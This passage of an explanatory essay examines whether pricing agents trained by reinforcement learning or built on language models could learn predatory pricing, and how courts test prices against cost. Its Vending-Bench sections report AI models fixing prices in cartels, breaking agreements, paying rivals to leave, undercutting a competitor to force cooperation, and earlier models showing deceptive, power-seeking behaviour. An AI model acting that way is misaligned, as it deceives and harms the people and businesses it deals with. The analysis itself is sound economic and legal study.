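However, a firm can score above zero without sacrificing anything, simply by gaining from a rival's exit. The formula leaves out any round before the exit in which the firm did better than the benchmark, and any round afterwards in which it did worse. Y and Z have positive average scores in the predation regime because one of them survives and gains customers from the other.

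The benchmark also changes every firm's prices, whereas Ordover and Willig asked what one firm would have earned from a milder action. Part of the measured sacrifice could therefore come from rivals pricing more aggressively to stay in the market. The measure is good evidence that a firm was better off excluding its rivals than coexisting with them, but weaker evidence about which of its prices were predatory.

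### Where the reward comes from

After the exit, X charges 1.16, which is higher than the price at which nobody would have bought anything in round 1. This happens because D rises as a firm gains customers, so in the model a larger customer base is willing to pay more.

If X instead served all three original groups of customers, and their willingness to pay had not changed, its best price would be 0.755 and it would earn 0.18 a round, less than half of the 0.42 in the example. Its profits without exit would also change, so this does not show that exclusion would be unprofitable. But the size of the reward depends heavily on an assumption about what happens to the departed firm's customers.

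The same assumption affects the welfare results. Pieroth and colleagues found that driving out a rival could leave buyers, and the market as a whole, better off than in the no-exit benchmark. Buyers gained little under competition. Their gains jumped when X's cost became just low enough to push out one rival, and again when it could push out both. They also jumped when X's cost became just high enough for X itself to be driven out. Around these points, prices had to fall furthest to force an exit. As the cost gap widened, exclusion became cheaper, so buyers gained less from the price war and prices were high for more of the game. Pieroth and colleagues conclude that the benefits of early price cuts and the loss of inefficient firms can outweigh the harm from higher prices later. Rey and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their model for markets where new rivals arrive often.

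In the example worked by hand, buyers are also better off, with a consumer surplus of 0.79 over four rounds compared with 0.59 in the benchmark. But three-quarters of that gain comes after the rivals have left, when X charges 1.16 instead of 0.80 or 0.95. Buyers appear to gain from a monopoly only because the model has raised the value they put on the product, so it would be unwise to conclude that real customers would benefit.

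The study also overstates consumer surplus by multiplying a firm's sales by the gap between D and its price, as if every buyer were willing to pay D. With a straight-line demand curve, buyers' willingness to pay falls steadily from D to the price, so their surplus is half that amount. The error doesn't change whether buyers gain or lose, but it counts their gains and losses twice as heavily as those of firms in total welfare. If one group gained and the other lost, it could turn a loss in total welfare into a gain or the reverse.

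### What kind of exclusion this is

Because of the price floor, the study shows only that agents can drive out rivals with prices above cost. The floor also prevented a rival about to lose its last customers from selling at a loss for one round to stay in the market, which might have been a sensible move.

In every regime, the firm that leaves has higher costs than at least one of the firms that stay. The simulation therefore doesn't reproduce the story of the two petrol stations, in which the chain wins because it has more cash. The agents have no cash to run out of, and the exit rule excludes the borrowing and reopened plants that McGee raised as objections. New firms can't enter either, so none can interrupt X's recoupment.

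The agents that saw only the round number learned only a list of four prices. X raises its price in round 3 because the third price on the list is higher, and it would do so even if both rivals were still there. This makes it harder to infer an intent to exclude from the policy. The agents that saw every firm's demand could have responded to a rival's weakness. They produced the same regimes, but that doesn't establish that they used the information.

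An earlier version of the work suggests that the four-round limit makes exclusion look harder than it is. Petersen (2023), in *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in a Discrete Time Oligopoly*, trained PPO agents in an almost identical market with the same price floor. With costs converted to the scale used here, X did not drive out Y or Z in a three-round game even at a cost of 0.6. The only exit was X's own, when its costs were well above its rivals'. In a ten-round game, a cost of 0.74 against the rivals' 0.8 was enough for exclusion, and X's profit was more than 25 times as high as at a cost of 0.76, where every firm stayed.

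Much of that jump may come from a more generous rule for dividing customers. Petersen kept the sum of the firms' demand levels constant after an exit. In the example, this would raise X's D to 3 and its profit to 1.55 a round, nearly four times the figure under the later rule. Petersen also could not check whether the ten-round results were an equilibrium, because the search could handle only three rounds. The method does have some indirect support, since a single PPO agent earned over 99 per cent of the highest possible profit against opponents that followed a fixed strategy with a known best reply.

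In the ten-round game, the two identical rivals also behaved differently from each other over a range of costs where X drove out both. One cut its prices early, stayed longer and profited from its customers halfway through. The other charged high prices from the start and was out of the market after the third round. The rival that held out earned about five times as much, and chance determined which one did so. Petersen compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. If both rivals had held out, both would have done badly.

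### Simulations without the price floor

No one seems to have independently replicated the 2025 study. No simulation seems to have let agents trained on profit both sell below cost and drive rivals out, though other work covers parts of this setup.

In *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (2024), one firm trained by reinforcement learning competed with firms with more limited decision-making. Once competition was strong enough, the trained firm's choice of price and output changed abruptly, and it took a large share of the market. The firm learned a strategy for gaining customers, but a large market share can come from efficiency and does not require rivals to leave the market.

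*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a market in which firms can sell below cost and go bankrupt. The pricing agents were language models that followed written instructions and were not trained on profit. Five firms sold one product to 50 consumers for 365 simulated days. Each firm started with 500 in cash and paid 1 per unit of stock and 2 a day in overheads. Each consumer compared three firms and bought from the cheapest.

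| Model setting the prices | Firms that went bankrupt | Final average price, as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

With Gemini 3 Flash, the firms undercut one another until they were selling below unit cost. Most bankrupted themselves this way, and the survivor charged a monopoly price. Karten and colleagues describe this as a crash, which fits their results better than predation does, although the two look similar. All the firms cut their prices, and without a no-exit benchmark there is no way to tell whether the survivor gave up profit to outlast the others.

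The market was also unusually hard on firms. The study's profit formula includes a tax of 5 per cent of a firm's cash each day, so a firm that sold nothing would go bankrupt in under two months. When customers could compare all five firms, more than 65 per cent of firms failed even though every one had instructions never to sell below unit cost, so below-cost prices can't fully explain the bankruptcies.

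Karten and colleagues did use reinforcement learning on a smaller model, but they did so to keep the market stable. The trained firms held their price at about twice unit cost, and the share of untrained competitors that survived alongside them rose from zero to 68 per cent.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose firms all stayed solvent in that market, behaved very differently when Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run simulated vending-machine businesses, set several models to compete. According to Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies*, Sonnet 4.6 paid competitors to leave and raised its prices once it was alone. Paying rivals to leave excludes them without a predatory price. But the model also undercut a competitor to make it accept a proposal to cooperate, which is closer to predation, since a firm can profit from a price war whether its rival gives in or leaves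 the market.

Such differences make it risky to generalise from one simulated market to another. *How language model agents reshape price competition* reports that prices are affected by the choice of language model, its instructions and how the seller deploys it. In its simulations, language-model agents could easily keep prices above the competitive level, the opposite of the crash in *Agent Bazaar*.

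## What agents would need to learn predation in a real market

The agents that Pieroth and colleagues trained could replay their four-round market 20 million times in ten minutes. An agent at the chain's petrol station would face a price war of a hundred days, a rival that might borrow to survive it, and a manager who could switch the agent off. No published experiment seems to have trained a pricing agent under such conditions. Most of the evidence on what such an agent would have to learn comes from experiments on collusion, which are relevant because colluding agents also give up profit now, by not undercutting each other, to earn more later.

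### Giving weight to later profit

An agent that maximises each day's profit has a discount factor of zero. The term for the next situation then drops out of the Q-learning formula given earlier, so each estimate becomes a running average of one day's profit. For the chain's station, that is €200 at a price of €1.90 and minus €100 at €1.60. After the independent closes, the agent earns €550 a day at €2.00, but this profit counts only towards the estimate for €2.00. Even after a thousand closures, the agent would have no reason to charge €1.60.

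An agent could still drive a rival out by accident. The most profitable price today might be one that a less efficient rival cannot survive, although Ordover and Willig would call that competition, since the firm sacrifices no profit. The agent might also charge too little because it is exploring or because its estimates are wrong.

An agent's wrong estimates can last a long time. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) simulated two sellers of the same product, with a unit cost of 2 and buyers who would pay up to 10. Some agents learned only from the price they had charged, while others also calculated what every other price would have earned that period.

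| How the agent learns | Median price, no weight on future profit | Median price, discount factor of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Only from the price it charged | 8.3 | 10 |
| From every possible price | Just above 2 | 6.25 |

The price of 8.3 cannot be part of a plan, because those agents gave later profit no weight. Both agents kept choosing a price that seemed good enough and rarely learned what a lower one would earn. An agent is less likely to get stuck at a price below cost, because it would record a loss every day and soon prefer another price. These agents could charge as little as 0.1, but in 1,000 runs with varying amounts of exploration, none settled below 2.13.

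Even a high discount factor may be too low. A price war that lasts a hundred days and then earns the chain an extra €350 a day for ever is profitable only if the daily discount factor is above about 0.992. An agent's discount factor applies per period, so for one that reprices every hour the equivalent threshold is 0.9997. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Alibaba's researchers used, an hourly agent would value €350 a hundred days away at about a hundred-millionth of a euro.

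Programmers cannot simply set the discount factor closer to 1, because the agents' value estimates then grow so large that they cause numerical problems. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) uses agents that maximise average profit per period over the long run, with no discount factor. Under that objective, a price war of any fixed length does not lower the long-run average if a permanent monopoly follows. If new rivals keep arriving, the chain's hundred-day price war still pays as long as each monopoly lasts more than 86 days on average. Frick chose the objective for technical reasons, but in a market that rivals could leave, it would remove one of the main obstacles to predation.

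There is good evidence that agents can learn to wait for profit. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) gave the first clear demonstration that pricing agents could learn collusive strategies on their own. On a scale where 0 per cent is the competitive level of profit and 100 per cent is the monopoly level, pairs of Q-learning agents reached about 85 per cent with a discount factor of 0.95, but only 16 per cent with a discount factor of 0.35.

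The agents also learned a kind of price war. If one undercut the other, the other cut its price for a time, and then both gradually returned to high prices. The retaliating agent accepts lower profit now because of how its rival will behave later, which is the closest the collusion experiments come to a predation phase. But the price war brings the rival back to a high price and leaves it in business.

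### Experience of rivals leaving

An agent trained to maximize profit has to learn that low prices can make a rival leave the market. It can't learn this in most collusion experiments, because the same firms stay in the market throughout. Asker and colleagues let agents price below cost but not exit. Frick's agents could neither price below cost nor exit, and Frick suggests simulating markets with entry and exit as a next step.

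Calvano and colleagues ran a version in which one firm entered and left the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. The other agents could observe whether that firm was present, so they could learn that they earned more when it was away, but their prices had no effect on whether it entered or left. This change reduced collusion more than any other they tried. The profit measure fell below 60 per cent, and both agents' strategies were best responses to each other in fewer than a tenth of the runs.

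A firm could also train its agent on past sales, as Alibaba's researchers did before they tested theirs on live prices. A single petrol station might have a neighbour close once in a decade, but a chain with 1,000 stations, each with one nearby rival, would have 20 rivals close each year if 2 per cent of them closed annually. That may be enough data for the agent to find a pattern, but it could easily be the wrong one. Petrol stations tend to close when demand is weak, and prices may be low then for the same reason, so the agent could wrongly conclude that price cuts had caused the closures. If managers had never tried a long price war, the records would also contain no evidence of its effects.

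In a simulator, someone has to write the rule for when a rival exits the market. The agent then learns about that rule, which may have little to do with how real rivals behave. If Pieroth and colleagues had let failing firms borrow, for example, their agents might have learned not to prey on weak rivals.

### Paying for the experiments

An agent that sets a low price for one day learns only what that day costs. To learn that a rival will eventually leave, it has to keep the price low for long enough, which simple exploration rarely does. Suppose an agent picks at random from 15 prices, three of which are low enough to hurt its rival. Its chance of picking a low price is one in five each day, but its chance of picking one ten days in a row is only about one in ten million. The two low-price rounds in the example worked by hand earlier would be far easier to find.

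More exploration does not necessarily solve the problem. Asker and colleagues let agents that gave no weight to future profit explore for 10,000 periods, at rates that declined at different speeds. With the most exploration, the agents still chose 40 per cent of their prices at random at the end, and the median price they settled on was 4.15, about twice the unit cost. Asker and colleagues doubt that this kind of exploration is practical, because it takes computing time and random prices could lose money.

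Some newer agents explore in a way that is more useful for learning predation. Frick's agents use soft actor-critic, a deep-learning method in which a neural network produces a range of prices to try and shifts the centre of that range during training. If the centre drifts down, the agent will charge many low prices in a row. In Frick's simulations, profits fell towards the competitive level before they rose, and prices were still close to the competitive level after 10,000 periods, more than a year if the agents reprice every hour. A weak rival might not survive that long. Its exit would be an unintended result of training, but it would give the agent its first data on what happens after a rival leaves.

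Learning also takes a long time. With mid-range settings, the agents in the 2020 study needed an average of 850,000 periods before their strategies stopped changing, which is 97 years if prices change hourly. Frick reports collusion within about 50,000 periods, or just under six years. Even then, only 36 per cent of the tests found that an agent's rival had learned to respond strongly enough to make undercutting it unprofitable.

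PPO, one of the algorithms that learned to exclude rivals in the four-round market, was faster. It reached more than 80 per cent on the profit scale in about 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly prices, but it did so by charging high prices whatever its rival did. This suggests that a fixed strategy is much easier to learn than one that responds to the rival. Predation on the empty road would need a responsive strategy, because the agent has to stop pricing low once the independent has closed.

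Asker and colleagues think it implausible that a firm would let an agent learn unsupervised in a real market for even a year. But a large chain could afford to experiment at a few stations, and experiments in a simulator cost almost nothing. A training run in the 2020 study took a few seconds of computing time.

### Connecting a late gain to an early price cut

An agent that goes through a complete price war still has to link the high profits at the end to a price it charged at the beginning. Q-learning does this slowly, because each update uses only one period's profit and the estimated value of the next situation.

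A shorter version of the petrol example shows how. Suppose the independent closes after three days at €1.60, and the chain's agent has a daily discount factor of 0.999. Sharing the road for ever is worth €200,000 to the agent. It has already learned that having the road to itself is worth €550,000. At first it values a price cut at €200,000 on any day, because it has not yet learned of any benefit or harm from one. The learning rate, α in the formula, is 0.15. The table shows how the agent's estimates change as it completes more price wars.

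| Price wars completed | Cut on day 1 | Cut on day 2 | Cut on day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €200,000 | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| 1 | €199,955 | €199,955 | €252,403 |
| 2 | €199,917 | €207,769 | €296,945 |
| 3 | €201,048 | €221,086 | €334,805 |

After the first price war, the agent's estimate is high only for the last cut. Its estimate for the first cut falls slightly, because it has recorded a day's loss and no gain to offset it. The results of the first two wars therefore discourage the agent from starting another, and it does so only when exploring. After the third, its estimate for the first cut exceeds €200,000 and it starts price wars deliberately.

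Each completed war moves the learned gain back by only one day, so this method needs at least a hundred closures to learn a hundred-day war. The agent must also observe how far the war has gone. In most of their experiments, the agents that Calvano and colleagues trained saw only the previous period's prices, so they could not have told the second day of a price war from the hundredth.

Other methods can learn from fewer closures. Frick's agents store past periods and learn from them in batches, so they could learn from the same price war many times. PPO can credit a whole run of prices with the profit that followed. That works well in a four-round game, but over a hundred days total profit also reflects the weather, the oil price and everything else that affected sales, so it is harder to tell whether the price cut helped.

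Extra information about demand can make an agent less likely to discover predation. In Asker and colleagues' simulations, agents that learned from every possible price could calculate exactly what another price would have earned that day, but not how it would have affected later profits. In the petrol example, a similar agent charging €1.90 could calculate every evening that €1.60 would have lost €100 that day, without ever learning that a hundred such days would have closed the independent. To learn that, it would need a demand model that also predicted closures.

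### Facing an unfamiliar rival

If firms train their agents in simulators, the agents will meet rivals they did not train against. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing trained agents with new partners. The profit measure fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, so most of what the agents had learned worked only with the original partner. Profits then recovered quickly to a slightly lower level than before, and the agents settled in less than a tenth of the original time.

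Asker and colleagues found a similar drop. In training, the agents that learned only from the prices they charged reached an average price of 9.08. When the researchers paired them with agents they had not trained with and turned off learning, the average over 10,000 periods was about 4.7. When the agents could keep learning, the average was between 4.8 and 6.3, depending on the starting conditions, and prices kept cycling.

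Predation might carry over to a new opponent better than collusion does. Two colluding agents must each learn to respond to the other, and different pairs settle on different arrangements. A predator needs its rival to lose money but doesn't need its cooperation. Calvano and colleagues point out that in zero-sum games such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss, almost everything learned in self-play can be used against a new opponent. A price war is closer to a zero-sum game than collusion is, though both firms lose money while it lasts.

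The main difficulty is that an agent can't easily observe how long a rival can sustain losses. An agent that had learned to expect rivals to exit after three days might lose money for months against an independent firm whose bank keeps lending to it. The rival's expectations matter too, as they do in the model by Rey and colleagues. An agent trained only against copies of itself would have no experience of an owner who refuses to close a family business.

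A pricing strategy that an agent learns in self-play can fail with people. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, 300 people played a pricing game in pairs, and some could use an agent that had learned to charge the monopoly price when it played against itself. By the last of five games, prices were lower in the groups that could use the agent than in the group that set all its own prices. People had often undercut the agent or overridden its advice. The experiment did not test predation, because the players had no production costs and could not leave the market.

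### Price floors and supervision

The agents that Pieroth and colleagues trained excluded rivals even with a price floor at unit cost, and removing a floor does not by itself lead to below-cost pricing. When Calvano and colleagues extended their range of prices to just below marginal cost, their agents still earned more than 60 per cent on the profit scale, as one would expect in a market with no exit, where selling at a loss brings little benefit.

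A manager might stop a price war that the software would have continued. In the petrol example, the station's accounts would show a loss of €100 on the first day and no gain for more than three months. Firms vary in how closely they supervise prices. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* cites a large online retailer whose algorithms set prices unless somebody intervenes, and hotels where the software only makes recommendations. Some new systems built on language models prepare price changes for a person to approve.

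Human control can also push prices down. In the experiment, more people adopted the agent when they could override it, and prices fell partly because they overrode it. A manager who wants a competitor gone might likewise approve a price war that the agent had started by accident, but then a person would have chosen the strategy.

### Language models may already know the strategy

Language models may not have to discover predation, because the text they learn from probably includes economics textbooks and court judgments that explain it. A model could suggest a price war on its first day, before it has seen a rival close or lost money on experiments. The owner can also set the model's planning horizon with one instruction, such as telling it to have as much money as possible at the end of the year.

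An agent can know about a strategy without using it. *How language model agents reshape price competition*, the October 2026 study that found deployment to be important, shows two quite different ways these agents cut or hold prices.

In one deployment, the model received a summary of its own recent profits and, every 25 periods, set the probability of charging each price on a list. Against four standard learning algorithms, including PPO, it earned 71 to 72 per cent of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 periods. It did this mainly by undercutting, and it had the lower price 57 to 60 per cent of the time in the last 200 periods.

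These price cuts were immediately profitable because the other algorithms learned slowly and were still charging well above the competitive price. The model did not have to give up profit and wait for a rival to leave, so the undercutting was not predation in Ordover and Willig's sense. The researchers could also reproduce most of the undercutting with a simple rule that favoured recently profitable prices and ignored what the rival might do next. The lowest prices on the list were the competitive ones, so a loss-making price war was impossible.

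In the other deployment, the model saw every past price, including its rival's, and set a new one each period. It also wrote notes on its plans, and 94 per cent of these mentioned matters such as avoiding price wars or keeping the rival's price high, compared with 34 per cent in the first deployment. It sometimes rejected an immediately profitable price cut because it predicted in its notes that the rival would respond with lower prices. Predation requires similar reasoning about how today's price will affect a rival's later behaviour, but here that reasoning led to higher prices.

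The notes are weak evidence of how the model chose its prices, as the researchers warn. What the notes discussed depended heavily on the information the model received. When it saw the full history and its rival's prices, 96 to 99 per cent of its notes were about the rival, compared with 3 to 6 per cent when it saw summaries and no rival prices. A seller that gives its model less information about competitors may therefore make predation less likely, although nobody has tested this in a market that a competitor could leave.

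### Price wars in Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs' vending-machine competition, Vending-Bench Arena, comes closer to a market in which predation could happen. The models share one location for a simulated year and can email, trade with and pay one another. Each starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2, and a business that misses the fee for ten days goes bankrupt. The score is the final bank balance, so a dollar earned late in the year fully offsets a dollar lost early on.

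Alliances in the Arena often break down. In a July 2026 round, when all the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum selling price of $2.15. According to Reece (2026), it cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) also describes this reversal. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also broke agreements with its rivals.

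At $2.14 a bottle, GPT-5.6 Sol was not pricing below cost on any obvious measure. It made 64 cents on each bottle, so selling four a day would cover the daily fee. Undercutting the agreed price by a cent could win customers immediately, which is an ordinary reason to break a price-fixing agreement. No other price in the round is known to have been below cost either.

None of the businesses failed, either. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Even Kimi K3 finished with more than six times its starting money. On this evidence, the round showed collusion and undercutting but no predation.

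Vending Times and TechRepublic both give Opus 5's average final balance in competition as $11,182, but TechFeed reports that figure for the version of the test in which each model runs its business alone. The difference of about $4,200 between that figure and the $7,000 Opus 5 earned in the Arena is only a rough guide to what a model might gain if its competitors disappeared, because the two tests are different markets. A model that drove out its rivals in the summer would also have only half the year left to collect that gain.

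In the Arena, agents have easier ways to profit from a rival than a long price war. Claude World describes an earlier round in which Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel with three other models that fixed prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. When GPT-5.2, one of the members, ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it supplies at markups of 22 to 75 per cent. The markups were harsh, but the sales gave a weakened competitor something to sell, whereas a predator would more likely have refused to supply it and cut its own prices.

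Behaviour also varies between models that probably had access to much the same economics. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors, and performed worse in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls the newer Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier models, which had shown deceptive and power-seeking behaviour.

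Andon Labs could test for predation by publishing each model's purchase costs alongside its prices and rerunning the same round with bankruptcy switched off. If a model charged less when its rivals could fail than when they could not, that would be evidence that it was giving up profit to drive them out.

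## Whether the price was below cost

American and European courts start by comparing a firm's price with its cost, which they can do from the firm's accounts. They cannot rerun a real market without the possibility of bankruptcy to find out what the firm would otherwise have charged. The price-cost comparison does not depend on who or what set the price, so it applies to a pricing agent just as it does to a human manager.

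### The Areeda-Turner rule

In *Predatory Pricing and Related Practices under Section 2 of the Sherman Act*, the Harvard law professors Areeda and Turner (1975) proposed the rule that most shaped the American test. They complained that courts were deciding cases with "empty formulae" such as ruinous competition and predatory intent, and they wanted a dividing line based on a firm's own prices and costs.

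Areeda and Turner chose marginal cost as the threshold for predatory pricing. A monopolist that sells a litre of petrol for less than the added cost of supplying it loses money on that litre, wastes resources, and may drive out an equally efficient rival. Areeda and Turner would treat such a price as predatory unless it still covered average total cost. They would allow any price at or above marginal cost, even if the monopolist could have earned more by charging more.

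Areeda and Turner tested the rule on a case much like that of the two petrol stations. A monopolist and a smaller rival have the same costs. Demand falls for two years, and the monopolist cuts its price to marginal cost, which is now below average total cost. The rival runs out of cash and closes. Areeda and Turner would still allow the price, because a higher floor would protect inefficient firms along with efficient ones, and setting it would require estimating demand and how rivals would respond to various prices.

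Business accounts rarely show marginal cost, so Areeda and Turner substituted average variable cost. Under the final version of their test, which the US Department of Justice quotes in *Competition and Monopoly*, a monopolist's price is conclusively lawful if it is at or above "reasonably anticipated average variable cost" and conclusively unlawful if it is lower. The words "reasonably anticipated" protect a firm that has just opened a plant and expects its unit costs to fall as output grows.

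### Brooke Group and AKZO

The US Supreme Court required a cost test in *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993). The cigarette maker Liggett accused Brown & Williamson of using rebates to wholesalers to sell generic cigarettes at a loss. The Court held that a plaintiff must prove that the prices were "below an appropriate measure of its rival's costs" and that the rival was sufficiently likely to recoup its losses. It didn't say which measure was appropriate, because both companies accepted average variable cost. According to an older account by Hovenkamp, most federal appeals courts use marginal or average variable cost, and only the Eleventh Circuit uses average total cost.

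The EU's Court of Justice had set out its own test two years earlier. AKZO, a large chemicals company, had cut its prices for flour additives to customers of a smaller rival, ECS. The court divided prices into three bands:

- **Below average variable cost:** the price is abusive, because a dominant firm has no interest in charging it except to eliminate competitors.
- **Between average variable cost and average total cost:** the price is abusive if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor.
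- **Above average total cost:** the price falls outside both prohibitions.

Most of AKZO's prices were in the middle band, above average variable cost but below average total cost. In January 1981, for example, it offered some of ECS's customers a bleaching agent for £532 a tonne, when its average variable cost was about £298 and its average total cost about £558. Under a rule that prohibited only prices below average variable cost, that price would have been lawful whatever AKZO had planned. Crocioni and Giardino-Karlinger (2022), in *Predation as a Leveraging Abuse*, call the middle band a European peculiarity.

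The two tests give different results for the chain's petrol station, where average variable cost is €1.50 a litre and average total cost is €1.70. In the table, the chain is assumed to be dominant on its road.

| Price per litre | Areeda-Turner rule | AKZO test |
|---|---|---|
| €1.75 | Lawful | Lawful |
| €1.60 | Lawful | Abusive if part of a plan |
| €1.48 | Unlawful | Abusive |

The last row depends on how a court classifies the attendants' wages of €50 a day. If it treats them as fixed, average variable cost falls to €1.45, so a price of €1.48 is above it and moves up a band. AKZO and the European Commission disagreed about how to classify labour. The Commission called it a variable cost, as most accounting systems do. The court found no direct link between labour costs and output in AKZO's figures, and treated labour as fixed. It added that no cost is fixed or variable by nature.

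### Which cost to use

Comparing price with marginal cost doesn't always reveal a sacrifice of profit. In Cheng and Nowag's example, a firm sells to ten customers at $5 each. To win an eleventh, it has to cut its price to $4 for everyone, and the extra unit costs $3 to make. The new sale earns $1, but the firm loses $10 on the other ten, so its profit falls by $9 even though its price stays above marginal cost.

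Edlin (2018), in *Predatory Pricing: Limiting Brooke Group to Monopolies*, would let a plaintiff count the $10 lost on the ten existing customers as a cost of the extra sale, which then costs $13 and brings in $4. The US Department of Justice proposed an equivalent measure in a case against AMR, the parent company of American Airlines, but the Tenth Circuit rejected it for reasons Edlin finds muddled. The measure assumes that the ten customers would otherwise have kept paying $5. If a competitor was about to offer them $4, the firm would have lost the $10 anyway. To use the measure fairly, a court has to estimate what would have happened without the price cut, which is the kind of inquiry Areeda and Turner wanted to avoid.

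Average variable cost can be too low a benchmark in industries where most costs are fixed. A chip designer spends heavily on development and comparatively little on each chip, so its price can be above average variable cost but far too low to recover its investment. The measure also favours firms that have replaced workers with machines, because their variable costs are lower even if they are no more efficient overall.

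The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted in September, keep the AKZO bands but allow two more practical measures to deal with these problems. The guidelines, which do not bind the courts, replace enforcement guidance from 2009 that the Commission has withdrawn (*Application of Article 102 TFEU*).

Average avoidable cost is an alternative to average variable cost. It is the amount per unit that the firm would have saved by not producing the output involved in the conduct. Suppose the chain rents an extra pump for €40 a day and sells 200 more litres a day. Those litres cost €290 in fuel and €40 for the pump, or €1.65 each. A price of €1.60 is below average avoidable cost but, if the pump counts as a fixed cost, above the station's average variable cost.

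Long-run average incremental cost can stand in for average total cost. It includes fixed costs and past investment specific to the product, but leaves out costs the firm would have had without it. If the station sold only petrol, both measures would be €1.70. If it also had a shop, and would have paid €120 of its €200 rent and insurance to run the shop alone, only €80 would count as a cost of petrol, and the long-run average incremental cost would be €1.58. The chain's price of €1.60 is above that, so it would not be predatory by this measure, even if the chain planned to ruin the independent.

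Edlin argues that no single measure of cost suits every case and that a plaintiff should be able to choose any of several, because a price below any of them shows that the firm gave up profit. The Commission instead tests whether a rival with the same costs could match the price without making a loss. The two approaches usually give the same answer for a human seller who knows what the product costs, but their answers can differ when an agent sells below cost for reasons that have nothing to do with rivals.

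### When every customer gets a different price

A price-cost test compares a seller's price with its cost, but software can offer each customer a different price. Suppose a seller's unit cost is 10, and its agent charges 800 loyal buyers 12 each and offers a price of 7 to 200 buyers who are considering a competitor.

| Group | Buyers | Price | Profit per sale | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
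| Loyal | 800 | 12 | 2 | 1,600 |
| Contested | 200 | 7 | −3 | −600 |
| All | 1,000 | 11 on average | 1 on average | 1,000 |

The seller's average price is above cost, so it passes the test on that measure. But it charges contested buyers 7, losing 3 on each sale, and a competitor with the same unit cost of 10 could not win those buyers without also making a loss. Targeting makes this strategy cheap. If the seller used to charge everyone 12, it has given up 1,000 in profit, compared with 5,000 if it had cut the price to 7 for everyone.

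Cheng and Nowag would leave the loyal buyers out of the average, since the seller never cut their price. The test would then compare 7 with 10, and the seller would fail. This seems right, because some buyers' greater sensitivity to price might explain offering them a discount but doesn't explain selling to them at a loss. Unless those sales bring some later benefit, the seller would earn more by not making them.

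European law already allows this approach. AKZO charged its own customers more than average total cost while offering ECS's customers less, and the Court of Justice treated the difference as evidence of a strategy to damage ECS. In its 2019 decision against the chipmaker Qualcomm, the Commission separately tested the prices paid by two strategically important customers, and the EU's General Court upheld this in 2024. The new guidelines allow an authority to test customers together or separately, depending on the circumstances, so a seller cannot be sure in advance which average the authority will use.

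Deciding who belongs in the contested group is harder. Cheng and Nowag suggest using the firm's own classification of its customers or, if none can be found, identifying the customers whose prices it cut when a competitor arrived. A neural network that turns a customer's data directly into a price may not contain any such classification, and defining the group by the price cuts can be circular. Suppose the agent charges 50 of the contested buyers 7 and the other 150 buyers 11.50. The average for all 200 is about 10.38, which is above cost. A court that looked only at the 50 would find a below-cost price of 7, but it would have chosen those buyers because their price was low.

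A court can avoid this by defining the group by facts other than price. AKZO targeted ECS's existing customers, and Qualcomm targeted two named companies. For an online seller, the group might be everyone who had recently bought from the competitor, including those who received no discount.

### Prices below cost while the agent explores

When an agent explores, what it learns from a loss-making price may be worth the loss even if every competitor survives. This challenges the assumption in AKZO that a dominant firm would charge so little only to eliminate competitors. Cheng and Nowag likewise argue that a profit-maximising firm has no good reason to sell below cost, even briefly, apart from short-term reasons such as promotions and clearing old stock, but exploration may be another reason.

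Whether the price was below cost depends heavily on the period over which a court averages prices. Suppose an agent at the chain's station sets a new price every hour. In 95 hours out of 100 it charges €1.90 and sells 40 litres an hour. In five scattered hours it charges €1.40 and sells 160 litres an hour. The average price per litre over the 100 hours is about €1.81, well above average total cost. A court that tested each hour separately would find the price below cost in five of them.

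The period should be long enough for low prices to do a competitor real harm, and no longer. The Commission's guidelines mention two factors for choosing it: the timing of competition between the firms and how often they set prices. The second might suggest testing each hour separately, but five scattered hours of cheap petrol would not put the independent out of business. Averaging over a whole year would also be misleading, since it could hide a price war lasting several weeks.

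An agent whose exploration drifts could still fail such a test. Frick's agents, which could not price below cost, spent thousands of periods near the competitive price. A similar agent without that limit might sell at a loss for weeks while still learning.

Areeda and Turner would probably not excuse a monopolist's loss-making prices as exploration. They considered a similar excuse, that a loss-making price was a promotion, and accepted it for new and small firms but not for monopolists. An established monopolist has other ways to attract customers, such as advertising, and its promotions are more likely to hurt competitors. A monopolist can also experiment without selling at a loss, by giving its agent a minimum price equal to average variable cost. The agent would learn less about demand at very low prices, but that seems a minor drawback for a firm with little reason to charge them. The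 monopolist would have to update the minimum as its costs changed.

### Prices below cost by mistake

An agent can also sell at a loss because it is bad at business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices, and its instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy.

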